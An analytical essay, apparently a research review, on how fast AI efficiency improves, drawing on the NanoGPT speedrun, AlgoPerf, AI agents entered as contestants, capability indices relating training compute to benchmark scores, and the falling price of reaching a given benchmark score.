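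### Why seconds and operations disagree

A FLOP count counts all operations equally, but chips perform some faster than others. An H100 can multiply 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. It also spends time fetching data from memory and waiting for the other seven chips. In October 2024, upgrading to a new version of PyTorch, a standard software library for neural networks, cut the record from 13.1 to 12.0 minutes. The model and its training were unchanged, so a FLOP count would show no gain.

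The difference between the speedup on fixed hardware and the reduction in operations can be large over longer periods. METR cites an estimate by Whitfill that training a model like GPT-2 became 707 times faster on fixed hardware after 2019. But Whitfill and Gundlach separately estimate that the number of operations needed fell by a factor of only 1.6 to 1.7 a year. Over seven years that compounds to a factor of 27 to 41, which leaves a factor of roughly 17 to 26 for performing the operations faster.

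Elapsed time is the better measure for a developer who already owns the chips. It is less useful for comparing methods, because a better method can lose to a worse one that has faster code, and the ranking could change on another chip.

### One small model, optimised on purpose

The speedrun avoids several weaknesses of the historical datasets. Everyone uses the same chips and aims for the same loss on the same test text, and anyone can rerun the code. Contestants don't choose their hardware budget after seeing how good their methods are, so Whitfill's objection to the statistical estimates mostly doesn't apply.

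The contest's weakness is that dozens of skilled people have spent more than two years trying to improve a single number. Some of their changes suit only this contest, such as setting one software limit to match the typical number of documents in a FineWeb batch. Others adjust settings that were already in the code. By METR's classification, shallow and moderately difficult ideas produced about 21-fold of the 31-fold speed-up.

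One way to check for overfitting to the contest is to try the winning methods on larger models:

| Model size | Version of the speedrun | Gain on the larger model | Gain on the small model at that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million parameters | January 2025 | 12-fold (5.8 hours to 29.3 minutes) | 15-fold |
| 1.5 billion parameters | October 2024 | 2.5-fold ($576 to $233) | 3.4- to 3.8-fold |

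Most of the gain survived in both cases, although the second comparison measured performance on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to passages, instead of loss. METR notes that the developers of two very large Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, adopted Muon. Karpathy also took many of the improvements in nanochat, the $73 replacement for GPT-2, from the speedrun, according to a post quoted by Willison (2026). *Modded-NanoGPT* nevertheless says that some of the methods probably won't scale, particularly those that impose extra structure on the network.

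All of these tests came before the last two records. Brunborg's method is the hardest to interpret. It uses the server's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle, to build a table from 37 billion fragments of text, showing which fragments follow each short sequence. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. Most of the benefit came from ordinary phrases, but the loss also fell from between 3.4 and 4.6 to below 0.2 on some passages that appear only a few times in the text, including one from *Moby-Dick*.

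The rules allow this because the target is the probability given to the test text, however a contestant produces it. But the table draws on nearly four times as much text as Karpathy's model used, and a network that reaches 3.28 with hints may have learned much less than one that reaches it without them. The sixfold gain is real for the contest's target, but it would be rash to count it as a sixfold gain in the efficiency of training language models.

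### Nine tasks in AlgoPerf

AlgoPerf, a contest run by the industry consortium MLCommons, is designed to prevent this kind of specialisation. The organisers fix the models, and contestants can change only the training algorithm, mainly the optimiser and its settings. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version, which has nine tasks, including image classification, speech recognition, translation and predicting the properties of molecules. Each entry trains on four A100 chips until it reaches a set score or runs out of time.

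The contest has two sets of rules. Under external tuning, an entry comes with a range of settings, and the organisers try several on each task and keep the best result. Under self-tuning, one configuration has to work on every task, and any time the algorithm spends adjusting itself counts towards its total.

The score rewards speed and reliability together. Let $\rho_s(\tau)$ be the share of tasks on which entry $s$ reaches the target within $\tau$ times the fastest entry's time. The score is the average of this share over a range of $\tau$:

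$$\text{score}_s = \frac{1}{\tau_{\max}-1}\int_{1}^{\tau_{\max}} \rho_s(\tau)\,d\tau$$

An entry that was fastest on every task would score 1. A near miss on a task earns nothing, and each score depends on who else entered, so scores from different rounds can't be turned into a rate of progress.

The margins in the first round were small. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025) reports that Distributed Shampoo won under external tuning, taking about 28 per cent less training time than the baseline, a 1.4-fold speedup. Schedule-Free AdamW was close behind at 27 per cent. Under self-tuning, Schedule-Free AdamW won with a saving of only 8 per cent, and every other entry was slower than the baseline.

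In the self-tuning results of September 2026, an updated Schedule-Free AdamW beat 12 other entries, though it reached the target on only six of the nine tasks. The runner-up was in effect a very well-tuned AdamW, the optimiser that most of the newer methods are meant to replace.

Muon, which was so important in the speedrun, came sixth. It rose to first when Kasimbeg and colleagues made the targets 12 per cent easier, so it had come close to the original targets on many tasks without reaching them. They criticise the speedrun for letting contestants change the optimiser and the model's design together, and for using such short runs, citing research in which Muon did best in short training runs but fell behind two rival optimisers in longer ones.

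Wall-clock time is also an imperfect measure in AlgoPerf. When programmed in JAX, another software library, the winning algorithm ranked lower and reached the target on a different set of tasks. Ranking the entries by training steps instead of time slightly raised some methods with slow steps, including the JAX version of Muon.

### AI agents as contestants

The speedrun's public history makes it a convenient test of whether AI agents can do this kind of research. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) turned it into 19 tasks. In each task, an agent received the code for one record and had to reproduce the improvement in the next, sometimes with hints ranging from pseudocode to a paper-like description. The agents struggled even with detailed hints.

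By April 2026, four official records credited an AI agent alongside a person. Each cut the time by 0.5 to 1.3 per cent. One of the agents, Station, found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months without any human noticing. METR thought that none of the four ideas was deep, but that they looked much like recent human contributions. The records don't show how much people guided the agents or how many attempts failed.

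METR (2026) later ran six expensive trials, starting from the March record of 85.56 seconds. It estimated from interviews that people needed about 16 hours, worth roughly $2,500, for each 1 per cent improvement. It then calculated the budget at which an agent's improvement equals what people would achieve for the same money. The result was between $0 and $3,000, and even at $3,000 the agent's gain is only about 1.2 per cent. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real but modest improvements.

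In June, a post listed by Backlist reported a larger step, with an AI-driven system cutting the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds.

The company Prime Intellect has tested agents on a separate track for optimisers, which counts training steps instead of seconds. In an earlier experiment with about 10,000 training runs, Prime Intellect found that agents were good at adjusting settings and combining known methods, but needed new human records to keep improving. For the next experiment it cut off their internet access, so that they couldn't look up other contestants' work. The starting version needed 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* gives the best results from 153 autonomous runs with 18 models:

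| Model | Steps | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% |
| Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% |

Fable 5 got down to 3,010 steps after a day and 2,726 after nearly nine days. The better models chose better experiments and were less easily misled by noisy results, but none found a fundamentally new method. All the winning techniques resembled published ones, which models without internet access could still have learned about in training.

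## Recent language models: computing power needed for a given capability

Speed contests measure progress on one small model. To study the large models companies have released since 2022, researchers have to compare finished models, using each one's training compute and a measure of its capability. Developers rarely publish comparable losses, and most of the recent benchmarks stop distinguishing between leading models within a year or two. Researchers have therefore combined many benchmarks into one scale of capability, then tracked the least training compute any model has needed to reach a given level on that scale.

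### One scale from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a public scale of this kind. It uses the approach that Ho and colleagues developed in 2025, which resembles a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

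Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope $\alpha_b$ sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model scores 50 per cent when its capability equals the difficulty.

Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare the difficulty of those benchmarks. Suppose every slope is 0.1, and one model scores 73 per cent on benchmark X and 27 per cent on benchmark Y. Its capability is then about 10 points above X's difficulty and 10 points below Y's, so Y is 20 points harder. If a second model scores 50 per cent on X and a third scores 50 per cent on Y, the third is 20 points more capable than the second, even though they have no benchmark in common.

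The real fit estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once. The 2025 paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index lists 41 benchmarks. The scale is defined so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. According to Epoch AI, when the index started, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of software tasks that models could complete. The fit uses no release dates or compute figures, so analysts can compare the results with both.

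A single number can't completely describe a model's capabilities. For example, Claude models do better on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, than their overall capability predicts, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. The compute needed for a given capability therefore depends on the mix of benchmarks used to measure it.

### The Bayesian revision

The 2025 paper used the single set of values that minimized the squared errors. By mid-November 2026, Epoch AI had switched to a Bayesian model, which produces a range of plausible values for each quantity. According to Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, the benefits are better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models.

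The new version is also set to allow for less random variation near the ends of a benchmark's range. If $\mu$ is a model's expected score and $\sigma_b$ is the benchmark's noise level, the expected spread is $2\sigma_b\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$. This equals $\sigma_b$ at a score of 50 per cent but only $0.28\sigma_b$ at 98 per cent, so a two-point error counts much more near the top. The rule for including a model is also stricter, requiring at least four scores between 10 and 90 per cent rather than just scores on four benchmarks.

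The new statistical model can't handle a score of exactly 100 per cent, so Epoch AI lowers such scores to 99.9 per cent. Tim H (2026) objects in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the results. It might do so because, under the formula, an expected score of 99 per cent on ARC-AGI, a puzzle benchmark with a slope of 0.21, puts an AI model 22 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99.9 per cent puts it 33 points above.

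Small errors in measuring capability lead to large errors in estimating compute. Epoch AI puts o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering), at 136.6 points, with a 90 per cent interval of 133.0 to 138.0. If capability rises with compute at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, the width of that interval corresponds to roughly a threefold difference in training compute.

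### Five estimates from one paper

The sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues report is only one of their estimates. They also tried other ways of separating better methods from more compute:

| Method | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Main method, for the most capable models | 6 | 1–50 |
| Main method, for the models with the best methods | 9 | 3–40 |
| Benefit from compute estimated from all models together | 2.7 | 1.1–6.5 |
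| Ordinary regression on compute and release date | 20 | 7–40 |
| Direct observation | 10 | 2–400 |

The ranges for the main method run from the lowest to the highest 95 per cent limit across three families of Llama models. The ranges in the third and fourth rows are ordinary 95 per cent intervals, and the range in the last row is just the spread of the results.

The third and fourth estimates differ mainly in $k$, the rise in capability for each unit of log compute. Ignoring release dates gives a $k$ of 0.22, which is too high because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods. The regression includes the date and implies a $k$ of about 0.12. For the same yearly rise in capability due to better methods, halving $k$ squares the efficiency gain. The regression has the same collinearity and selection problems as the 2024 statistical estimate.

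The main method reduces both problems by estimating $k$ within families of models, but it uses only 12 models, four from each of three families. The results range from 4-fold to 20-fold across families, and the high end comes from Llama 3.1 alone. Ho and colleagues don't know why Llama 3.1 differs and trust its result less, but they had no strong reason to drop it.

Direct observation does not require $k$. Ho and colleagues took a narrow band of capability, started with the first model whose training compute was known, and then selected each later model that needed less compute than any before it. If at least three models qualified, they fitted a line. Ten overlapping bands gave yearly gains of 2, 2, 3, 5, 10, 10, 20, 40, 300 and 400. They put this method in an appendix because they considered it unreliable.

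### How few models set a slope

In December 2025, another researcher argued that direct observation deserved more weight because it draws on more models than the 12 behind the main method. The researcher used a different capability score, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averages ten benchmarks, and measured how fast the compute needed to reach a score fell, using every fifth point on the index. The median gain was 16-fold a year. A mean weighted toward the better-supported scores was 57-fold a year, usually rounded to 60.

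The median is a safer figure than the weighted mean. At a score of 45, the fitted line implied a gain of about 30,000-fold a year. Without that level, the weighted mean falls from 57 to about 25, while the median hardly changes. The line at 45 starts with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with roughly a tenth of the estimated compute. This gap does not mean that algorithms became ten times more efficient in that week.

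Ho and colleagues give a similar warning about GPT-5. It came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. If a later model needs $x$ times less compute after $m$ months, the yearly gain is $x^{12/m}$, so the same fivefold difference can give almost any rate:

| Time between the two releases | Implied gain per year |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 5 |
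| 6 months | 25 |
| 3 months | 625 |
| 1 month | $5^{12}$, or about 244 million |

The two models came from different companies, and the gap mostly shows that one used far more compute than the other to reach a similar result. Chance differences like this have less effect on longer series, but most of the lines in the December analysis were based on eight models or fewer, and the three lines for the highest capability levels were based on only two models each.

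The first model in a series can also distort the slope. GPT-4 is the first point on the lines for scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20 because the less capable models before it lacked either a published compute figure or a score. It scored 21.5, so it used far more compute than a score of 5 required, which makes the later fall in compute look too steep.

One critic thought the result depended on Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, both widely seen as using compute inefficiently. Removing them lowered the weighted mean to 44 but left the median at 16, and the critic withdrew the claim. A related problem is that companies keep the compute figures for many of their best models secret. If OpenAI's o1 reached Grok 3's level first with less compute, as seems plausible, the line should start lower.

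The researcher's overall estimate, which Epoch AI includes in its February 2026 review, was a 20-fold gain a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200. That interval corresponds to a halving time of about seven weeks to a year for the computing power needed.

### Catch-up and frontier progress

These falling lines measure catch-up progress, which helps small companies match last year's leading model. Frontier progress determines what the leading model can do next year.

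Developers catching up to a leading model know that its capability is achievable, often know something about how to achieve it, and can train on the model's outputs. Frontier developers lack these advantages. Also, a method that reduces the computing power a small model needs may not help a very large one.

The top score on the capability index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 in November 2026, above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

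More compute and better methods both contribute to this rise. In their 2025 paper, Ho and colleagues found that the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year on their scale, about half the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Using their main approach, they attribute about 0.30 units of that to better methods, which leaves a little under half for compute.

### 809 models on one benchmark

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, attribute much more of frontier progress to compute. They used the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning. The models were released between October 2022 and March 2025, and none had reasoning training.

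The regression predicts each score from the model's training compute, release period and developer, and treats the remainder as the efficiency of that particular model. Scores are in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of correct to wrong answers. Ten times the compute added 0.79 to the log-odds. Models from the last period scored 0.69 higher than models from the first with the same compute and developer. A model from the first period would have needed $10^{0.69/0.79}$, or about 7.5, times as much compute to make up that difference.

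The factor of 7.5 is for shared progress, meaning improvements available across the industry, over the whole study. The midpoints of the first and last periods are about 20 months apart, so the yearly gain is roughly 3.5-fold. But the middle period already had a slightly larger advantage than the last one, which implies that shared progress stopped around the middle of the study. The result also changes a lot with the choice of models. Applying the same conversion to the regressions for smaller groups gives:

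| Models included | Gain from shared progress over the whole study |
|---|---|
| All 809 | 7.5 |
| 122 from major developers | 2.2 |
| Half of those 122, with the least compute | 1.7 |
| Half of those 122, with the most compute | 51 |

The estimates of 2.2 and 1.7 are not statistically different from no progress. The larger gain for bigger models is consistent with an advantage that grows with scale, but 61 models are too few to establish one.

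Mertens and colleagues also tracked the least compute that major developers needed for a score of 15 per cent, after correcting for lucky guesses. It fell 50-fold, from $10^{23.1}$ FLOP for Google's Flan-UL2 to $10^{21.4}$ FLOP for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Shared progress and the companies' own techniques contributed about equally. However, Nvidia derived Minitron from a larger model, and the comparison leaves out the compute used to train that larger model. When small developers are included, the fall is about 8,000-fold, which again shows how strongly a single unusual model can affect the minimum.

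At the frontier, the comparison runs from Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2 per cent, to GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6. Training compute rose nearly 5,000-fold between them. The contributions to the rise in log-odds were:

| Source | Contribution |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| The company's own techniques | +0.3 |
| Efficiency of the particular model | −1.3 |
| Total | +2.5 |

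(The parts don't add up exactly because of rounding.) Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute accounts for 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier. As a rough check, multiplying the 5,000-fold rise in compute by 7.5 gives the growth in effective compute, and compute accounts for about four-fifths of that growth on a log scale.

This conclusion depends heavily on GPT-4.5. OpenAI hasn't published its training compute, and the figure of $10^{27.6}$ FLOP is a website's estimate, of a kind Mertens and colleagues describe as very uncertain. If the true figure were ten times lower, compute would contribute about 2.1 instead of 2.9. They found the same general pattern without that website's models. But they also excluded ten reasoning models, which represent one of the biggest recent changes in methods, and this probably explains part of their disagreement with Ho and colleagues. They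 report that including those ten makes frontier progress less dependent on compute, although compute remains the largest factor.

### A 41-fold spread within companies

Efficiency varies widely even within one company. Among the ten major developers, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as compute-efficient as models at the 10th, after allowing for the company and the release period. That gap is equivalent to two models with the same compute scoring 65 and 35 per cent. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, the spread was 186-fold, so some of the variation probably comes from models built for particular subjects.

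Efficiency also varied widely between companies. Microsoft's models were about 60 times as efficient as those of small developers, while DeepSeek's were 2.3 times as efficient. Microsoft is known for its Phi models, which were trained largely on synthetic text, and the calculation leaves out the compute needed to generate that text.

This spread weakens the direct estimates of catch-up. If the efficiency of models varies 41-fold for reasons unrelated to their release date, one will eventually be unusually efficient as companies release more of them. The lowest compute at a given capability level will therefore keep falling, even if the typical model never becomes more efficient.

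### Training after the main run

Most compute figures cover only the main training run, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train it further on example answers, human preferences and, for reasoning models, problems whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI's review cites an estimate by Anson Ho and Arden Berg (2025) that early reasoning models amounted to roughly a tenfold efficiency gain on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and on mathematics problems.

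The scale in the 2025 paper gives a similar order of magnitude. OpenAI's o1 scores 2.28 at its highest setting, compared with 1.77 for GPT-4o, an earlier model without reasoning training. If both used the same compute in their main training runs, which OpenAI hasn't disclosed, the difference in score corresponds to a factor of about 21 in compute. Estimates from the three Llama families range from 13 to 70.

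These factors are too high if the extra training took much compute. Suppose a reasoning model matches an older model, and its main run used a tenth of the older model's compute. If its later training used 10 per cent as much compute as its main run, the true gain is a factor of 9.1, not 10. If the later training used as much as the main run, the gain is a factor of 5. Companies publish too few of these figures for anyone to calculate a trend. Anthropic's safety policy informally estimates a rate of threefold a year for improvements after the main run, but gives no reasoning.

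Reasoning models also use more compute for every answer. A count of training compute leaves this out, so part of the measured gain is compute moved from training to use. The shift hardly matters to someone who needs only a few answers, but the older model may be cheaper for a company serving millions of people.

### Overall guesses

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in January 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. Companies can run controlled comparisons that outsiders can't, but Amodei published no data to support the figure.

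In the Epoch AI review, Ho guesses a higher figure of around tenfold a year including later training, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50 times. Ho finds the implications hard to accept. At that rate, the methods behind DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as those behind GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, although the two designs don't look that different. Better data and gains that grow with scale could explain some of this, but Ho isn't sure they explain all of it.

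Comparing GPT-3, released in 2020, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, gives a slower rate. The two models used about the same training compute, but the newer one did much better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. That improvement is equivalent to a 2- to 5-fold gain in compute a year. The estimate uses only one pair of models, but because they were released five years apart, it is much less sensitive to the exact release dates than the comparison of GPT-5 and Grok 4.

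### Models tuned to benchmarks

All these estimates would be too high if developers had learned to raise benchmark scores without improving their models as much at other work. They can train on questions that resemble a benchmark's, or report only the results that look good. Newer models have had more chance to benefit, because the benchmarks already existed when developers trained them.

Ho and colleagues tested for this by comparing benchmarks on which leading companies had reported results with those on which none had. They used only benchmarks from 2024 or later, to keep the two groups similar in difficulty. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to about two and a half months of frontier progress. But random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large.

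This is mildly reassuring, but the test had only 9 benchmarks in one group and 10 in the other, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Even 0.12 units corresponds to a factor of 2 in compute at the average $k$ of 0.168. If tuning added that much in one year, a true threefold gain would look like a sixfold one.

In the review, Ho replies that tuning should make people only slightly more sceptical of fast rates, because models also improve somewhat on tasks that nobody trained them for. Epoch AI also runs some benchmarks itself and uses independent leaderboards, which limits selective reporting but doesn't stop developers from training for the tests. There is some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, tune more aggressively than others. Training compute is easier to calculate for these models because their developers more often publish the model's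 size and the amount of training data, so tuning may inflate measured efficiency gains more than the capability frontier.

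## The falling price of a given benchmark score

Training-compute figures don't include the computation needed to run a model. Developers rarely publish how much computation an answer takes, but they do publish prices. Researchers can therefore choose a benchmark score and track the lowest price at which any model reaches it.

Companies charge by the token, which is a fragment of text that the model reads or writes. The price of answering one question is roughly

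$$\text{price} = \text{tokens} \times \text{operations per token} \times \text{cost per operation} \times \text{markup}$$

Better methods reduce the number of tokens, or the operations per token if a smaller model can do the same work. Cheaper chips, or less idle time, reduce the cost per operation. The markup is above 1 if the company profits from each answer and below 1 if investors subsidise its customers. Halving any of these four factors halves the price, so a price series reflects changes in hardware, competition and subsidy as well as in algorithms.

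### Thirteen times cheaper each year

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, tracked the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023, the price of a given score has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter. At that rate, the price after a year is $0.53^4$, or about 8 per cent, of the original, roughly a 13-fold fall.

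Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give an example from the science test GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's o3, which they date to January 2025, could score 75 per cent for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall. This is a fall of more than 80-fold a year, much faster than the average.

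The rate also varies between benchmarks and over time. Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics problems and 7- to 10-fold on game puzzles. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) reports that costs on FrontierMath changed little between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in mid-2026.

The price of a given score falls more slowly as time passes since a model first reached it. At first, the price falls by 66 per cent a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later, it is falling by 32 per cent a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. If the rate declines steadily in between, the price falls roughly 300-fold over the two years, whereas extending the initial rate would predict a fall of about 5,600-fold. The 13-fold average therefore depends on the mix of old and new scores in the data. It is probably too low for a score first reached last month and too high for one first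 reached in 2023.

Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competitors catch up. If so, some of the early fall in price is a shrinking markup. But the first model to reach a score is often large, and developers can later match it with a smaller model that needs fewer operations per token. That would be a real efficiency gain, and it would also make the price fall fastest at the start.

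The effect of subsidies is harder to observe. In a comment on the summary by Roodman and Bye, Nils Lehr objects that AI companies lose money, and expects the curve would be much flatter if prices included those losses. However, a constant subsidy doesn't affect the rate of decline. If companies had gone from charging the full cost to charging half of it over three years, prices would have fallen by a factor of 2, whereas a 13-fold yearly fall compounds to a factor of about 2,200 over the same period. A growing subsidy could make the measured fall somewhat too fast, but it would have to be enormous to account for most of it.

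### Dividing out hardware and markup

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to isolate the algorithmic part. Hans Gundlach, who also led the MIT retraining experiments, and three co-authors collected archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied the lowest price per token for each model by the number of tokens the model had used on a benchmark. They then fitted

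$$\ln(\text{price}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln\frac{s}{1-s} + \beta_2 t$$

where $s$ is the model's score and $t$ is time in years. With the score held fixed, the price falls by a factor of $e^{-\beta_2}$ a year. Their main sample leaves out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price, because a buyer who cared only about those two things would not choose it.

To remove the effect of shrinking markups, the paper repeats the fit with open-weight models only. Any company with suitable chips can sell access to such a model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. The paper then adjusts for the fall in hardware prices, which it takes to be 30 per cent a year, equivalent to a factor of $1/0.7$, or 1.43. On GPQA Diamond, the price of open models fell 4.60-fold a year, and dividing by 1.43 leaves a 3.22-fold annual fall after the hardware adjustment.

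| | GPQA Diamond | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall in price, all models | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Yearly fall in price, open models | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Part due to cheaper hardware | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Remainder, attributed to algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 90% interval for the remainder | 1.5–6.8 | 1.4–7.9 |

Gundlach and colleagues put the overall fall at 5- to 10-fold a year and the algorithmic part at about 3-fold. Dividing the first row by the second gives a rough estimate of the effect of shrinking markups, a factor of 1.15 on the science test and 2.5 on the mathematics test. The parts multiply back to the total, so for science $1.15 \times 1.43 \times 3.2 \approx 5.3$. They also found that prices fell 4.7-fold a year on a coding benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, but they had too few models to conclude much, and the interval includes a possible rise.

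The two remainders agree closely, but they come from many of the same models and use the same figure for hardware. Each interval is the interval for open models divided by 1.43, which assumes the fall in hardware prices is known exactly.

The result depends heavily on leaving out models that offered poor value. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open model, prices on GPQA Diamond fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than the decline they estimate from hardware alone, which taken literally would mean that algorithms got worse. They think this is because developers were aiming for other things, such as speed or other skills. That is plausible, but the filter also creates some of the measured decline, because a later model stays in the sample only if it beats earlier ones on price or score.

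### Do open-model prices follow costs?

The method works even if prices differ from costs, as long as the ratio between them stays the same. Suppose the companies running open models had cut their markup over cost from 50 per cent to 10 per cent during the study's 19 months. That would account for a factor of about 1.2 a year in the price decline, and the remainder attributed to algorithms on GPQA Diamond would fall from 3.2 to about 2.6.

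In an earlier analysis, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues report that prices for the same open model vary considerably between companies. The model's developer often charges more than rivals do, perhaps because customers trust it to run its own model properly. Companies also trade price against speed, since serving many users at once is cheaper but makes each of them wait longer. Using the lowest price for each model reduces both problems. Gundlach and colleagues concede, though, that many sellers probably still set up their systems for fast replies, so even that price may be above the lowest possible cost.

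Some savings also require a provider to have many customers. One common technique keeps a chip busy by constantly adding new requests to those it is already processing, which works only if enough requests arrive. Growing demand could therefore lower the cost of running a model even if the model and its software stay the same.

Despite these problems, the separation is useful for forecasting. Competition can lower prices only until they reach cost, whereas better methods could keep lowering the cost itself. If much of the overall fall in prices came from shrinking markups, prices should fall more slowly in future even if research continues at the same pace.

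### What counts as better hardware

A newer figure for hardware prices barely changes the result. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen by 49 per cent a year since 2023. Dividing 4.6 by 1.49 leaves 3.1. The same division reduces Roodman's 13-fold fall to about 9-fold, and this remainder includes the effects of both algorithms and markups. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, however, then roughly doubled as most new spending shifted to Blackwell, a new generation of chips.

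A bigger problem is that these figures measure how many operations a chip can perform, but a chip running a language model spends much of its time fetching the model's parameters from memory. A new chip with faster memory can therefore produce more tokens per second without performing operations any faster. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, introduces an index that also accounts for memory and for communication between chips. Li uses this index in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and finds that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

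Each unit of raw computing capacity therefore did about 1.8 times as much useful work as a year earlier. If hardware had improved in the same way during the price study, it would have contributed a factor of about $1.49 \times 1.8$, or 2.7, leaving only 1.7 for algorithms. Li published these figures a year after the price series ended, so they may not apply to it. But the factor left for algorithms could be much smaller than 3 if hardware improved in ways that operation counts don't measure.

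The remainder also includes changes that most other studies would not count as algorithmic efficiency gains. In their earlier analysis, Gundlach and colleagues cite storing a model's parameters with less precision and scheduling requests better. Both make answers cheaper without necessarily reducing the number of operations, so a threefold yearly fall in cost is not the same as a threefold fall in computation, even if every other step is right. The figure happens to match the statistical estimate for training, but neither confirms the other because they measure different things.

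### Tokens and answers

Price per token can move in the opposite direction from price per question. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two OpenAI models that scored about 27 per cent on FrontierMath:

| | o4-mini, high effort | GPT-5.2, low effort |
|---|---|---|
| Date | April 2025 | December 2025 |
| Output tokens for the benchmark | 43 million | 5 million |
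| Relative cost | 3 | 1 |

The newer model used almost nine times fewer tokens but cost only about three times less, so each token must have cost nearly three times as much. Judged by token prices, AI would have seemed to get more expensive over those eight months, although the same score had become cheaper. Token prices can also mislead in the opposite direction, when a reasoning model costs less per token than an older model but uses so many more tokens that each answer costs more.

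Wrong answers also cost money, so *Cost-of-Pass* measures the expected cost of getting one correct answer. If each attempt costs 30 cents and has a 75% chance of success, a correct answer costs 40 cents on average, assuming the user can recognise it. Gundlach and colleagues report that this cost fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on one set of mathematics problems and by a factor of 3.2 a year on a harder set.

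Token prices also fall much more slowly within a market tier than at a fixed score. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, finds that prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones. An economy model in 2026 is far better than one in 2024, so much of the progress within a tier appears as higher quality instead of a lower price.

Although the price of a given score has fallen, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the top-scoring model on each benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Both can happen when record scores take more computation. If the price of computation falls 10-fold but a record score takes 100 times as much computation, setting the record costs 10 times more. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the improvement over time among the best-value models was associated with spending more per question.

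None of these measures covers the full cost of a finished piece of work. Another reader of Roodman and Bye's summary points out that a business also pays for repeated attempts, checking and human approval. That reader expects the total cost to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year.

### From 9-fold to 900-fold

In 2025, Ben Cottier and three colleagues at Epoch AI had published a much wider range. They found that the price per token for a given level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level. The price of matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond fell 40-fold a year. Their published data reveal how little evidence is behind some of the rates:

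| Performance to match | Prices in the fit | Period covered | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU | 6 | 19 months | 9 |
| GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond | 6 | 21 months | 40 |
| GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond | 4 | 7 months | about 900 |

The fastest rate comes from four prices per million tokens: $7.50 for GPT-4o in May 2024, $6.00 and $2.19 for two later models, and $0.12 for Microsoft's Phi 4 in December. A line through the other three prices falls about 30-fold a year, so including Phi 4, a small model, makes the estimate nearly 30 times larger.

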